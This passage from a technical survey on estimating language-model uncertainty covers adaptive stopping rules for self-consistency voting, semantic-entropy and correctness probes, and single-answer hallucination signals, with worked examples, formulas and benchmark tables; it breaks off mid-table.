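An accurate entropy is more useful when its actual value matters. Corrected scores depend less on N than plain ones do, so a review threshold can stay the same when the sampling budget changes. They also allow a fairer comparison between two models sampled different numbers of times. In both uses, the average over many questions is more trustworthy than any single score, because the corrections remove bias but add scatter.

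## Deciding question by question when to stop sampling

Nearly all the methods so far draw the same number of samples for every question, which wastes computation on the easy ones. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.98, the first four samples all agree 92% of the time, and further samples almost never change the majority. If its two leading answers to another question have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a majority vote over a hundred samples still picks the less likely one about 16% of the time. A stopping rule checks the answers as they arrive and continues sampling only while the result is in doubt.

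Most stopping rules come from work on self-consistency, where the goal is to find the model's most common answer. A confidence score requires measuring how common that answer is, and a rule that works well for finding the answer can still give a poor estimate of its frequency.

### The first stopping rules

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a rule called Adaptive-Consistency, which compares the two most common answers. Let $q$ be the leader's share of the probability that the two have between them. Before sampling, the rule treats every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $v_1$ votes for the leader and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the probability that the leader really is the more common answer is

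$$P(q > \tfrac12) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}{\int_{0}^{1} q^{v_1}(1-q)^{v_2}\,dq}.$$

Sampling stops when this probability passes 95%. If all the votes agree, the formula reduces to $1-(1/2)^{v_1+1}$.

| Votes | Probability that the leader is ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 93.75% | continue |
| 4–0 | 96.9% | stop |
| 3–1 | 81% | continue |
| 5–1 | 93.75% | continue |
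| 6–1 | 96.5% | stop |
| 8–2 | 96.7% | stop |

One dissenting answer raises the minimum from four samples to seven, and a second raises it to ten.

Across three models and 17 reasoning and programming datasets, the rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average than a fixed budget, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. With a cap of 40 samples per question, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed an average of 10.0 and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7.

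In *Escape Sky-High Cost*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler rule called Early-Stopping Self-Consistency. It draws samples in windows of five, or eight for competition mathematics, and stops when all the answers in one window are the same. GPT-4 needed an average of 8.0 samples instead of 40 on school arithmetic and 42.4 instead of 64 on competition problems, with practically the same accuracy.

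Both methods' savings are relative to budgets of 40 or 64 samples, which are much larger than most users of uncertainty scores would choose. Adaptive-Consistency never stops before the fourth sample, so with a cap of five it can save at most one sample. With a cap of ten and two possible answers, it takes 5.4 samples on average if the more likely answer has a probability of 0.9, and 8.1 if that probability is 0.7.

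### Evidence beyond the votes

Newer rules stop sooner by using more than the vote counts. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, attach a confidence $C_t$ to each sampled answer $R_t$, usually computed from its token probabilities. Each candidate answer $a$ then gets the score

$$s(a) = \prod_{t:\,R_t = a} C_t \prod_{t:\,R_t \neq a} \frac{1-C_t}{K-1},$$

where K is the number of candidates, including one that stands for all answers not yet seen. The program rescales the scores to add up to one and stops when the highest passes a threshold.

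Suppose sampling stops once an answer scores at least 0.95, and the first sampled answer is Vienna, with a confidence of 0.9. The candidates are Vienna and "other", and Vienna scores 0.90. If the second answer is also Vienna with a confidence of 0.9, its score rises to 0.988 and sampling stops. If the second answer is Salzburg with a confidence of 0.6, Vienna's score drops to 0.82 and sampling continues.

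In tests on five reasoning benchmarks with models of 7 billion parameters, the most efficient version cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a 16-sample vote. Adaptive-Consistency, an older rule, was equally accurate in the same tests with 8.6 calls, so the reduction relative to older rules is smaller. Aghazadeh and colleagues also set each threshold to the lowest value that matched the accuracy of the full vote, so the method may save fewer calls on new questions. On GPQA, where the confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, the method still needed 12.4 calls and lost 2.1 points. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) instead modifies Adaptive-Consistency, replacing the vote counts in its formula with sums of calibrated stated confidence.

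Another way to get more from each sample is to make the samples less alike. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) have the model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program, which a computer then runs. If the two answers match, sampling stops. Otherwise the two methods alternate until an answer from one matches an answer from the other, or the Adaptive-Consistency rule ends sampling. The reasoning in words tends to contain arithmetic errors, while the programs tend to contain wrongly set up formulas, so the same mistake rarely appears in both.

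They tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, on 500 questions from each of five datasets of mathematical, financial and table-based problems. Two samples were enough in 78.6% of cases. The method used 4.3 samples on average, compared with 7.2 for Adaptive-Consistency and 9.1 for the window rule. Its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for both of the others. Stopping when the first two answers in words agreed gave clearly lower accuracy, so the gain comes from the change of method, not just from a looser rule.

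Matching answers were safe in at least 99% of cases, where Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. The share of correct answers can therefore be lower than 99%. For example, if the model misreads a yearly pay rise as a single one, the matching answers and the full vote can both give the same wrong result.

All these rules require waiting for each answer before deciding whether to sample another. In tests by Aghazadeh and colleagues, stopping after an average of 6.7 calls cut the average time per question from 46 to 24 seconds, but this comparison assumes that the fixed budget also runs one call at a time. Sixteen calls run in parallel could finish sooner than seven run one after another.

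### One budget for many questions

With a separate stopping rule for each question, the total number of samples isn't known in advance. If a batch of questions has a fixed sample budget, one can instead move samples from the easy questions to the hard ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) starts with two samples per question. Questions whose two answers agree get no more, and the others share the rest of the budget equally. For example, with four questions and a budget of 16 samples, the first round uses eight. If the answers to two of the questions disagree, each of those questions gets four more samples, for a total of six.

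At an average of four samples per question, this raised accuracy by 2.3 points over an equal split, averaged over five open models and five datasets. For gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 66.2%, close to the 66.4% of Adaptive-Consistency. However, Nguyen had to tune Adaptive-Consistency's threshold for every model and dataset so that it used the same average number of samples. The advantage over an equal split shrank as the budget grew, and at 16 samples per question no result was significantly better.

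The hardest questions got the most samples but not the largest gains. On level 5, the hardest level of a competition mathematics set, a small Qwen model averaged 4.8 samples per problem and gained 1.5 points, compared with 3.3 samples and 3.4 points on level 2. More votes don't help when the model almost never produces the right answer.

*PETS* (2026) divides a shared sampling budget among questions by a different criterion, the chance that each question's vote matches the vote unlimited samples would give. In Nguyen's comparison, it did worse than an equal split when the budget was four samples per question, because its first round used a quarter of the budget. It caught up by 16 samples per question.

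When questions share a sampling budget, their uncertainty scores are harder to compare, because the highest possible entropy depends on the number of samples, N. The simplest comparable score uses only the first two samples, which every question has.

### How many samples a narrow lead requires

The rule that half the gap takes about four times the samples also applies to finding the most common answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, draw on earlier results to give a more precise version. If the two most common answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a small gap $\Delta = p_1 - p_2$, a rule that picks the wrong one with probability at most $\delta$ needs about

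$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples on average. This is a limit for very small $\delta$, so at 5% it is only a guide.

The paper's main contribution is to show that a rule can need fewer samples if it uses the model's full answer probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option after it finishes reasoning, such as 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. Ordinary voting keeps only the letter the model picked. Using all four probabilities can reduce the required N to as little as $\ln(1/\delta)/\ln(1+\Delta)$, which grows only as $1/\Delta$. The table applies the theory to two possible answers and an error rate of 5%, using the exact form of the first formula.

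| Probabilities of the two answers | Samples, from answers alone | Samples, from full probabilities at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 149 | 16 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 598 | 31 |

The best case requires every chain of reasoning to end with the same probabilities. In the worst case, each chain ends with all the probability on one option, so the probabilities give no information beyond the answer's letter.

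Huang and colleagues tested the new rule on 90 multiple-choice questions with a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters. When they created artificially close contests by flattening the answer probabilities with a temperature of 32, the new rule needed 77 samples on average, while rules based on letters needed about 1,700. At the model's normal temperature, the new rule identified the most common answer within 128 samples in 90.8% of runs, only slightly more than the 89.3% for the best alternative. The gain was larger for a weaker model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters (56.6% against 37.5%). A reasoning model's answer is usually settled before the model writes it down, so reasoning models are probably close to the worst case for the new rule. The method also needs token probabilities and a known list of options.

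### Checking after every sample

A rule that checks the votes after every sample has many chances to stop when an answer is ahead by luck. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Adaptive-Consistency stops on the less likely one by the tenth sample in 6.8% of runs, despite its 95% threshold. The threshold describes an average over all the values of $q$ assumed possible beforehand, so it doesn't limit the error on any particular question. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) also notes that the threshold is not a bound on the error.

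The window rule has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues use a normal approximation to estimate that a window of eight settles on the wrong answer with probability at most 0.002. The exact probability is $0.5^8$, or about 0.004, when the model gives that wrong answer just under half the time. A question can also go through as many as eight windows, each of which is another chance to settle on a wrong answer.

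Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee however often someone looks at the data. One such test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and, before each sample, bets half their current money on Vienna against Salzburg. Each Vienna multiplies the money by 1.5, each Salzburg multiplies it by 0.5, and any other city leaves it unchanged. If Vienna is no more common than Salzburg, the bets don't make money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A user can check after every sample, stop once the money reaches 20 units, and conclude that Vienna is more common than Salzburg, with at most a 5% risk of error. Eight Viennas in a row are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$.

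PPR-1v1, a rule from 2022, gives the same kind of guarantee. With two possible answers and a 5% error rate, it stops when the samples split 8–0 or 11–1, while Adaptive-Consistency stops at 4–0 or 6–1. The guarantee roughly doubles the minimum number of samples.

Qiu and colleagues define a class of admissible stopping rules that includes both. An admissible rule depends only on the counts of the two most common answers and never stops after a single sample. If it continues at some pair of counts, it also continues after one more vote for the runner-up, or after one more vote for each. Anyone with the full list of answers can check that sampling stopped when the rule required, although the paper shows that a provider who charges per sample can still reorder and pad the list without breaking the rule.

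With open-ended questions, the most common answer may also not have come up yet. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows sampling to stop only when the chosen answer beats the runner-up in a betting test and a lower bound on its probability exceeds an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. The upper bound falls slowly and is still 0.35 after 12 samples at an overall error rate of 5%.

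On emergency-department cases, where Qwen3-30B mostly repeated one answer, the rule confirmed the most common answer at least 98% of the time after about 12 samples on average. In a simulation with more varied answers, it needed 234 samples. Ota and colleagues prove that the number needed depends on how probable the most common answer is and how far it leads the others, but not on how many different answers the model might give. This is useful for questions that draw many different answers, such as the science olympiad problems in their tests, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 per problem.

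The budget may run out before a test reaches a decision. *BARS* (2026) proposes a rule that refuses to answer when it can't identify the majority answer reliably enough within the budget.

### Why early stopping inflates agreement

Four matching answers are good evidence that Vienna is the most common answer, but weak evidence of whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.99. The agreement score is still 1.0. The rule stops sampling when agreement happens to be high and continues when it happens to be low. Later samples can therefore dilute chance disagreement but not chance agreement, which biases the final score upward.

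The table shows the size of the effect when there are two possible answers and Adaptive-Consistency is capped at ten samples. The figures are exact averages over all possible sequences.

| Probability of the leading answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of samples | 5.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Agreement with a fixed N = 10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with early stopping | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
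| The same, with one vote added to each answer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The window rule is more extreme because it stops sampling when all the answers in a window agree. With windows of five samples, a cap of 40 samples and an answer that the model gives with probability 0.7, 78% of runs end with a unanimous window. A score computed from that window alone would be 1.0 in all of those runs.

Early stopping that is efficient for voting can also be inefficient for detecting errors, because it can make the agreement score worse at ranking questions. Suppose the model's leading answer is right on one question, where it has a probability of 0.9, and wrong on another, where it has a probability of 0.7. With early stopping, the agreement score ranks the two correctly with probability 0.78, counting ties as half, and uses an average of 6.8 samples per question. Drawing exactly seven samples for each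 question raises that probability to 0.82, and drawing ten raises it to 0.87. The rule stops at 4–0 in 66% of runs on the first question and 25% on the second, and the scores tie whenever both stop there.

Studies that measure this on real models seem to be scarce, since papers on stopping rules for voting mainly report accuracy and the number of samples. Nguyen reports an AUROC of 0.78 for a small Qwen model, but this is for disagreement between the first two samples, before any reallocation. Ciosek and colleagues found a better AUROC with adaptive sampling, but their rule stops when the entropy estimate is precise enough, not when the answers agree. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) tests an adaptive agreement rule on AI agents, among other methods, and concludes that agreement is not a reliable confidence signal. It makes no claims about calibration for scores that it evaluates only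 as rankings.

### What to report instead

The easiest fix is to add one vote to each of the two leading answers before computing the share. A 4–0 result then gives 5/6, or 0.83, instead of 1.0. This removes most of the bias for uncertain questions but makes the model look too uncertain on easy ones (last row of the table). It also leaves the ranking unchanged, because questions that end 4–0 still tie with each other. The model's stated confidence could break some of these ties.

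Another option is to compute the score from a fixed number of initial samples, so that the stopping rule can't bias it. Adaptive-Consistency always draws at least four samples, so the share of the first four that match a separately drawn main answer is available for every question without extra sampling. This score takes only five values and ignores everything after the fourth sample. When the ranking matters more than the vote, a fixed N is simpler.

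Users who need a guarantee can use the same betting argument to report a lower bound on the answer's probability. A test of whether the probability could be as low as $q$ multiplies the gambler's money by $(1+q)/2q$ for every matching answer and by 1/2 for every other one. The largest $q$ at which the money has reached 20 units is a lower bound with 95% confidence, whenever sampling stops. After four matching answers and no others, the bound is only 0.31, and after ten it is 0.59. The test of Ota and colleagues includes a refined version of this bound. The bound applies only to an answer chosen before sampling begins, so it can be used for a separately drawn main answer but not for the winner of the vote.

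None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is correct. Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that their score at stopping can serve as that probability, but only if every confidence used to compute it is exact. In practice, users have to run the procedure with its stopping rule on questions with known answers and record how often the answer is right after a 4–0 result, a 6–1 result and so on. A curve for converting scores to probabilities would be wrong here if it were fitted at a fixed N = 10, because a score of 1.0 would then mean ten matching answers instead of four. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) develops a more formal version that uses known answers to set a reliability guarantee and includes an early-stopping procedure designed to preserve it.

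## Predicting the score without repeated sampling

Stopping rules reduce the number of samples, but most still need at least two per question. If a model's internal activations indicate how much its answers would vary, a probe can estimate the uncertainty from one answer, or before the model starts writing. Repeated sampling is then needed only once, on the questions used to train the probe.

### Training a probe on semantic entropy

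Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, build such a probe in four steps:

1. For each training question, the model writes a main answer, always choosing the most likely next token. The program saves the activations at one layer and one token position. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they are a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The model writes ten samples at temperature 1, and the program computes their discrete semantic entropy.
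3. A threshold divides the entropies into high and low.
4. Logistic regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best predict these labels from the activations $h$:

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

For a new question, the model writes one answer and the program applies the formula. Applying the formula takes about 4,096 multiplications, while generating one more token takes billions. Training needs no reference answers, because the labels come from the model's own samples.

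The threshold minimizes the total squared distance between each question's entropy and the average of its group. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.09 and 1.61 nats. A threshold between 0.50 and 1.09 gives a total of 0.32, compared with 0.69 for a threshold just below 0.50 and 0.81 for one just above 1.09. The first four questions therefore count as low and the last two as high.

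The program can read the activations at the last token of the answer or at the last token of the question. Reading them at the end of the question lets a system decline to answer before generating anything. But the score then depends only on the question, so a lucky right answer and a wrong answer to the same question get the same score.

### How well the probes work

Kossen and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They trained the probes on 2,000 questions for short answers and 1,000 for full-sentence answers. With short answers, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes on later layers generally worked better, and probes applied before the answer did only slightly worse than those applied after it.

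Some of the highest values are on BioASQ, where a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. Many BioASQ questions are yes–no questions, which have few possible answers and so tend to have low entropy. A test on TriviaQA is better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 a passage containing the answer along with each question, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions, which had clustered around a 90% chance of high entropy, also fell, although the probe had not been trained on prompts with such passages.

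Kossen and colleagues compared how well entropy probes and probes trained directly on correctness detect wrong answers. On new questions from the training dataset, the two performed about equally, with the entropy probes' average AUROC minus that of the correctness probes ranging from −0.020 to +0.028 across models and answer lengths. On datasets not used in training, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher in every case, by 0.022 to 0.105.

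Kossen and colleagues found that entropy is easier to predict from a model's activations than correctness. They suggest this is because entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world. A correctness probe may also learn shortcuts that fail on other datasets, such as recognising a subject in which the model is usually right. The finding fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

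The probes in these comparisons used five adjacent layers joined together. For the smaller Llama 2, that makes 20,480 numbers per question, about ten times the number of training questions. The layers were chosen by their AUROC on the familiar datasets, so a probe on a single layer may do somewhat worse.

Ordinary sampling with N = 10 still detected errors better than either kind of probe on unfamiliar datasets. The paper plots this gap but doesn't state its size. In *SEReDeEP*, Wang (2025) builds the probes into a detector for systems that retrieve documents and writes that they keep over 90% of "evaluation accuracy", but Kossen and colleagues report no such figure.

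### The break-even point

Training on 2,000 questions takes one main answer and ten samples for each, or 22,000 generations. If the probe replaces ten extra samples per query, it recovers this outlay after 22,000/10 = 2,200 queries. In general, the break-even point is

$$Q = \frac{n\,(N_{\text{train}}+1)}{N_{\text{replaced}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training questions, $N_{\text{train}}$ the number of samples for each, and $N_{\text{replaced}}$ the number of samples that each later query would otherwise have needed. A probe that replaces five samples breaks even after 4,400 queries, and one that replaces two after 11,000.

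A company that gets a thousand questions a day and now draws ten samples for each would save as many generations as the training used, 22,000, in about two days. If it now draws two samples per question, this would take eleven days. At $10 per million output tokens, the training answers cost $6.60 if they are 30 tokens each and $2,200 if they are 10,000 tokens each. For short answers, the engineering work will therefore usually cost more than the generations.

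A correctness probe needs only the 2,000 main answers for training, and it saves that many generations over its first 200 queries. But someone has to mark those answers, which takes 33 hours at a minute each. Both kinds of probe also need a marked test set, and must be retrained whenever the model changes because the new model's activations will differ.

The calculation assumes that the probe is an acceptable substitute for ten samples. If it detects fewer errors than they do, it should be compared with the smallest N that detects errors equally well. For example, if three samples match the probe's AUROC, the probe replaces three samples rather than ten and breaks even after about 7,300 queries.

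### Noise in the training labels

The probe's labels come from ten samples, so chance affects them. The composer question has answer probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a true entropy of 0.80. If the threshold is 0.70, ten samples score above it only 47% of the time, so the label is nearly random. A question with two answers at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 always gets the label "low", because two clusters can't score above 0.69.

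Random errors of this kind don't necessarily change the order in which a probe ranks questions. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips at random, a question whose true chance of a high label is $p$ now gets one with probability

$$\tilde p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

This probability still rises with $p$ as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. With 10% of labels flipped, chances of 0.2 and 0.9 become 0.26 and 0.82, so their order is preserved. But the differences between chances shrink to 80% of their original size, so training needs about $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.6$ times as many questions for the same precision. In practice, the flips are concentrated near the threshold, where a wrong label does less harm.

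Systematic errors in the labels are worse, because training on more questions doesn't average them out. If the clustering program regularly separates a full date from a bare year, the probe learns to flag questions about dates. If the model confidently repeats a misconception, the label is "low", and the probe learns to treat the activations behind that misconception as a sign of certainty. A probe trained on semantic entropy therefore misses consistent errors, as semantic entropy itself does. A correctness probe can in principle detect them, since its labels come from reference answers.

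The same 22,000 generations could instead cover about 3,700 questions with five samples each, or 7,300 with two. With two samples, the label depends only on whether they differ, so it is much noisier, but the probe is trained on a wider range of questions. Kossen and colleagues used ten samples throughout, so their results don't show which division is better.

Anyone who already has ten samples for 2,000 questions can test this without generating more. They can train one probe on 1,000 of the questions with all ten samples (11,000 generations) and another on all 2,000 with four samples each (10,000 generations). The probe that detects more errors on a separate set of marked answers indicates whether the next batch should go to more samples per question or to more questions.

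### A wider retest

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of probe with other detectors on 17 datasets, using newer models. The sampling methods all used the same five samples, drawn at temperature 1. The table gives the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity needs only one answer because it is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities.

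| Score | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, N = 5 | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment, N = 5 | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Correctness probe (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

For three of the four models, the entropy probe beat the semantic entropy of five samples, by up to 0.185. This is surprising, since the probe is meant to imitate semantic entropy. It may be because training averages out the chance errors in individual scores. With only five samples, many questions also get the same score, whereas a probe's output varies continuously.

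A weak baseline probably also explains part of the result. Semantic entropy did much worse here than in most of the tests described earlier, and SelfCheckGPT did better with the same five samples. On mathematics, semantic entropy was close to chance for both Llama models (0.509 and 0.516). The answers were step-by-step solutions, and two correct solutions may not entail each other. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes beat well-implemented sampling.

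The correctness probe did as well as or better than the entropy probe for every model, with a lead of 0.16 for the smaller Qwen3. However, Li, Fang and colleagues trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on 20% of the same one, which favours trained methods, and correctness probes in particular. These results and those of Kossen and colleagues suggest using a correctness probe for a stable stream of questions with known answers, and an entropy probe when reference answers are missing or the questions are likely to change.

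### Probes for long texts

A single score is not very informative for a long text in which most claims are right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train a probe that scores every token as the model generates it. They focus on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text.

Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, found the entities in the training texts, checked whether evidence supported them, and labelled those without support as fabricated. The probe applies the same logistic formula as before to each token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong, so the training gradually shifts from labelling every token in the phrase to requiring just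 one high score.

Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger version that adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the model's layers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual texts) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in training) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
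| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probe's lead is largest on long texts, where sampling also takes the most computation. The earlier claim-by-claim procedure took about 144 calls for a short biography, while a token probe needs none beyond those used to generate the text. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the linear probe had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored higher than the probe (0.938 against 0.918), and on MATH, semantic entropy was about equal to it (0.852 against 0.845).

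The labels somewhat favour the probes. Claude labelled the long test texts the same way as the training texts, so a probe can raise its AUROC by learning Claude's consistent labelling errors, which semantic entropy can't do. A person agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 checked entities. When the researchers inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

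Even the best probe is not accurate enough to act on alone. On LongFact, the LoRA version found 72% of fabricated entities while flagging 10% of the supported ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities are fabricated, it flags 72 of them and 90 supported ones, so fewer than half of the flags are right. When Obeso and colleagues made the model stop and decline whenever a token scored too high, it lost about half of its correct answers before errors fell meaningfully. The method also isn't designed to catch false links between real entities, such as crediting a real book to a real author who didn't write it.

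Probes trained on short answers don't transfer well to long texts. They scored about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long texts, however many short examples they were trained on. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when applied to short answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises linear token probes for missing nonlinear patterns and replaces them with small neural networks. A better classifier may help, but the transfer results suggest that the choice of training texts matters at least as much.

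A probe can also check text from a different model. Obeso and colleagues passed each model's texts through the other four, and the AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. A probe on an open model can therefore check text from a closed one, although the open model has to process the whole text again.

A linear probe leaves the model it monitors unchanged, but LoRA adapters change the model unless the operator runs a separate copy. A penalty for departing from the original next-token probabilities kept this change small for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the AUROC stayed at 0.89.

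### Signals from a single answer

The simplest alternative to a probe is the probability of the answer, which the Bayesian estimator at N = 1 also uses for its ranking. In the OpenHalDet table, perplexity beat both sampling scores for all four models. This baseline needs no training and almost no computation.

Token probabilities also show how close the alternatives were at each step, which the probability of the chosen token alone doesn't. Moslonka, Randrianarivo and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, average the entropy of the next-token probabilities over an answer of L tokens:

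$$\text{EPR} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,j}\ln p_{k,j}.$$

Here $p_{k,j}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at step $j$, and K is the number of candidates the provider reports. Ten candidates are usually enough. For Mistral Small, the tokens outside the top ten had a combined probability below 0.0001 at more than half the steps.

Because the EPR is an average over tokens, it can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three cities at one position and a probability of 1 to every other token in the answer, the EPR is 0.20 nats for a four-token answer and 0.04 for a twenty-token sentence. A trained version, WEPR, therefore adds the largest contribution at each rank to the average and learns a weight for each rank from marked answers.

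Moslonka and colleagues compared both with SelfCheckGPT, in a version that measured how similar ten samples were to the main answer. The figures are averages over four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

| Score | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, N = 10 | 0.754 | 0.641 |
| EPR, one answer, no training | 0.774 | 0.653 |
| WEPR, one answer, trained on TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.693 |

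All three scores did worse on WebQuestions, including the two that involve no training, so most of the drop reflects a harder dataset. But WEPR's lead over SelfCheckGPT shrank from 0.089 to 0.052, which suggests some of what WEPR learned was specific to TriviaQA. Scoring an answer took about 80 microseconds, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT.

The same weights worked well on a different task, telling whether a model had answered questions about a company's annual report with or without the relevant page. WEPR's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.64 to 0.80 for SelfCheckGPT. The test used only 50 questions, and an answer given without the page isn't necessarily wrong.

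These scores can fail to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts, the problem meaning clusters were designed to solve. Moslonka and colleagues, who tested only short factual answers, saw this mainly at the beginning of answers, where a model can choose among many openings.

### Scoring part of an answer, or only the question

Scoring an answer before it is complete could let a system abandon bad answers early. Logit Magnitude, a method from Zhu and colleagues, uses logits, the raw scores a model assigns to candidate tokens before converting them into probabilities. At each step, the program measures the size of the largest positive logits. It averages the M highest values in the answer so far and stops when no new token has entered the top M for a set number of steps.

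| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy: AUROC | Tokens | Logit Magnitude, stopped early: AUROC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, NewsQA | 0.761 | about 157 | 0.750 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 0.667 | 430.2 | 0.770 | 38.2 |
| Gemma4-4B, emrQA | 0.671 | 216.1 | 0.740 | 17.8 |

Generating one answer instead of ten accounts for nearly all of the saving. With Qwen3.5-4B, stopping early saved another 12% to 25% of that answer's tokens with almost no loss of AUROC, but a user who wants to see the answer needs the remaining tokens anyway. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was above 0.3, so the small differences in AUROC mean little.

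Logit Magnitude is less well founded than token entropy. Counterintuitively, it treats larger raw scores as a sign of uncertainty. Adding the same constant to every raw score changes the magnitude but not the probabilities, so the measure can differ between two models that give identical probabilities. With Llama 3 on emrQA, it did worse than a score based on probabilities, a result Zhu and colleagues attribute to Llama's poorly calibrated raw scores. It therefore needs testing on each new model.

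The paper's second method, MetaUE, uses only the prompt. A ready-made embedding model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and a small neural network is trained to predict the Logit Magnitude score from it. On Qwen3.5-4B, MetaUE reached an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.733 on the three datasets without generating any tokens. That is below semantic entropy on NewsQA but above it on emrQA. Training the network on correctness labels instead worked even better.

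MetaUE estimates how difficult a question is for the model, so, like a probe applied before the model answers, it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Its training sets were also much larger than those Kossen and colleagues used. CoQA supplied 108,647 training questions with one answer each. If MetaUE replaces a method that draws ten samples per query, it takes about 10,900 queries to save as many answers as the CoQA training set required, and about 32,000 queries for the 320,142 questions from emrQA.

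The method transferred well between similar datasets. When trained on CoQA and tested on NewsQA, it had an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.717 when trained on NewsQA. Losses were larger when it was transferred between medical records and general questions. Across models, a version trained on Gemma's scores was nearly as good for Qwen as one trained on Qwen's own. A version trained on Qwen's scores did clearly worse for Gemma, at 0.576 to 0.675, compared with 0.617 to 0.719 for one trained on Gemma's own.

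### Doubt in the reasoning trace

Single-answer methods save the most with reasoning models, whose samples are so long. Their providers often hide the token probabilities of the reasoning but show the text or a summary of it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, look in this text for words that express doubt, such as "maybe", and words that signal checking, such as "verify". With $h$ expressions of doubt and $v$ of checking, they compute

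$$\text{HVR} = \frac{h}{v+1}.$$

A trace with four doubts scores 2 if it has one check and 0.5 if it has seven. The full score puts this ratio and the model's stated confidence on a common scale, then combines them. Models express doubt in different words, so the program builds a word list for each model from 90 of its traces. The answers in those traces don't need to be labeled right or wrong.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice datasets. These averages cover all 21 combinations.

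| Score | Reasoning traces per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
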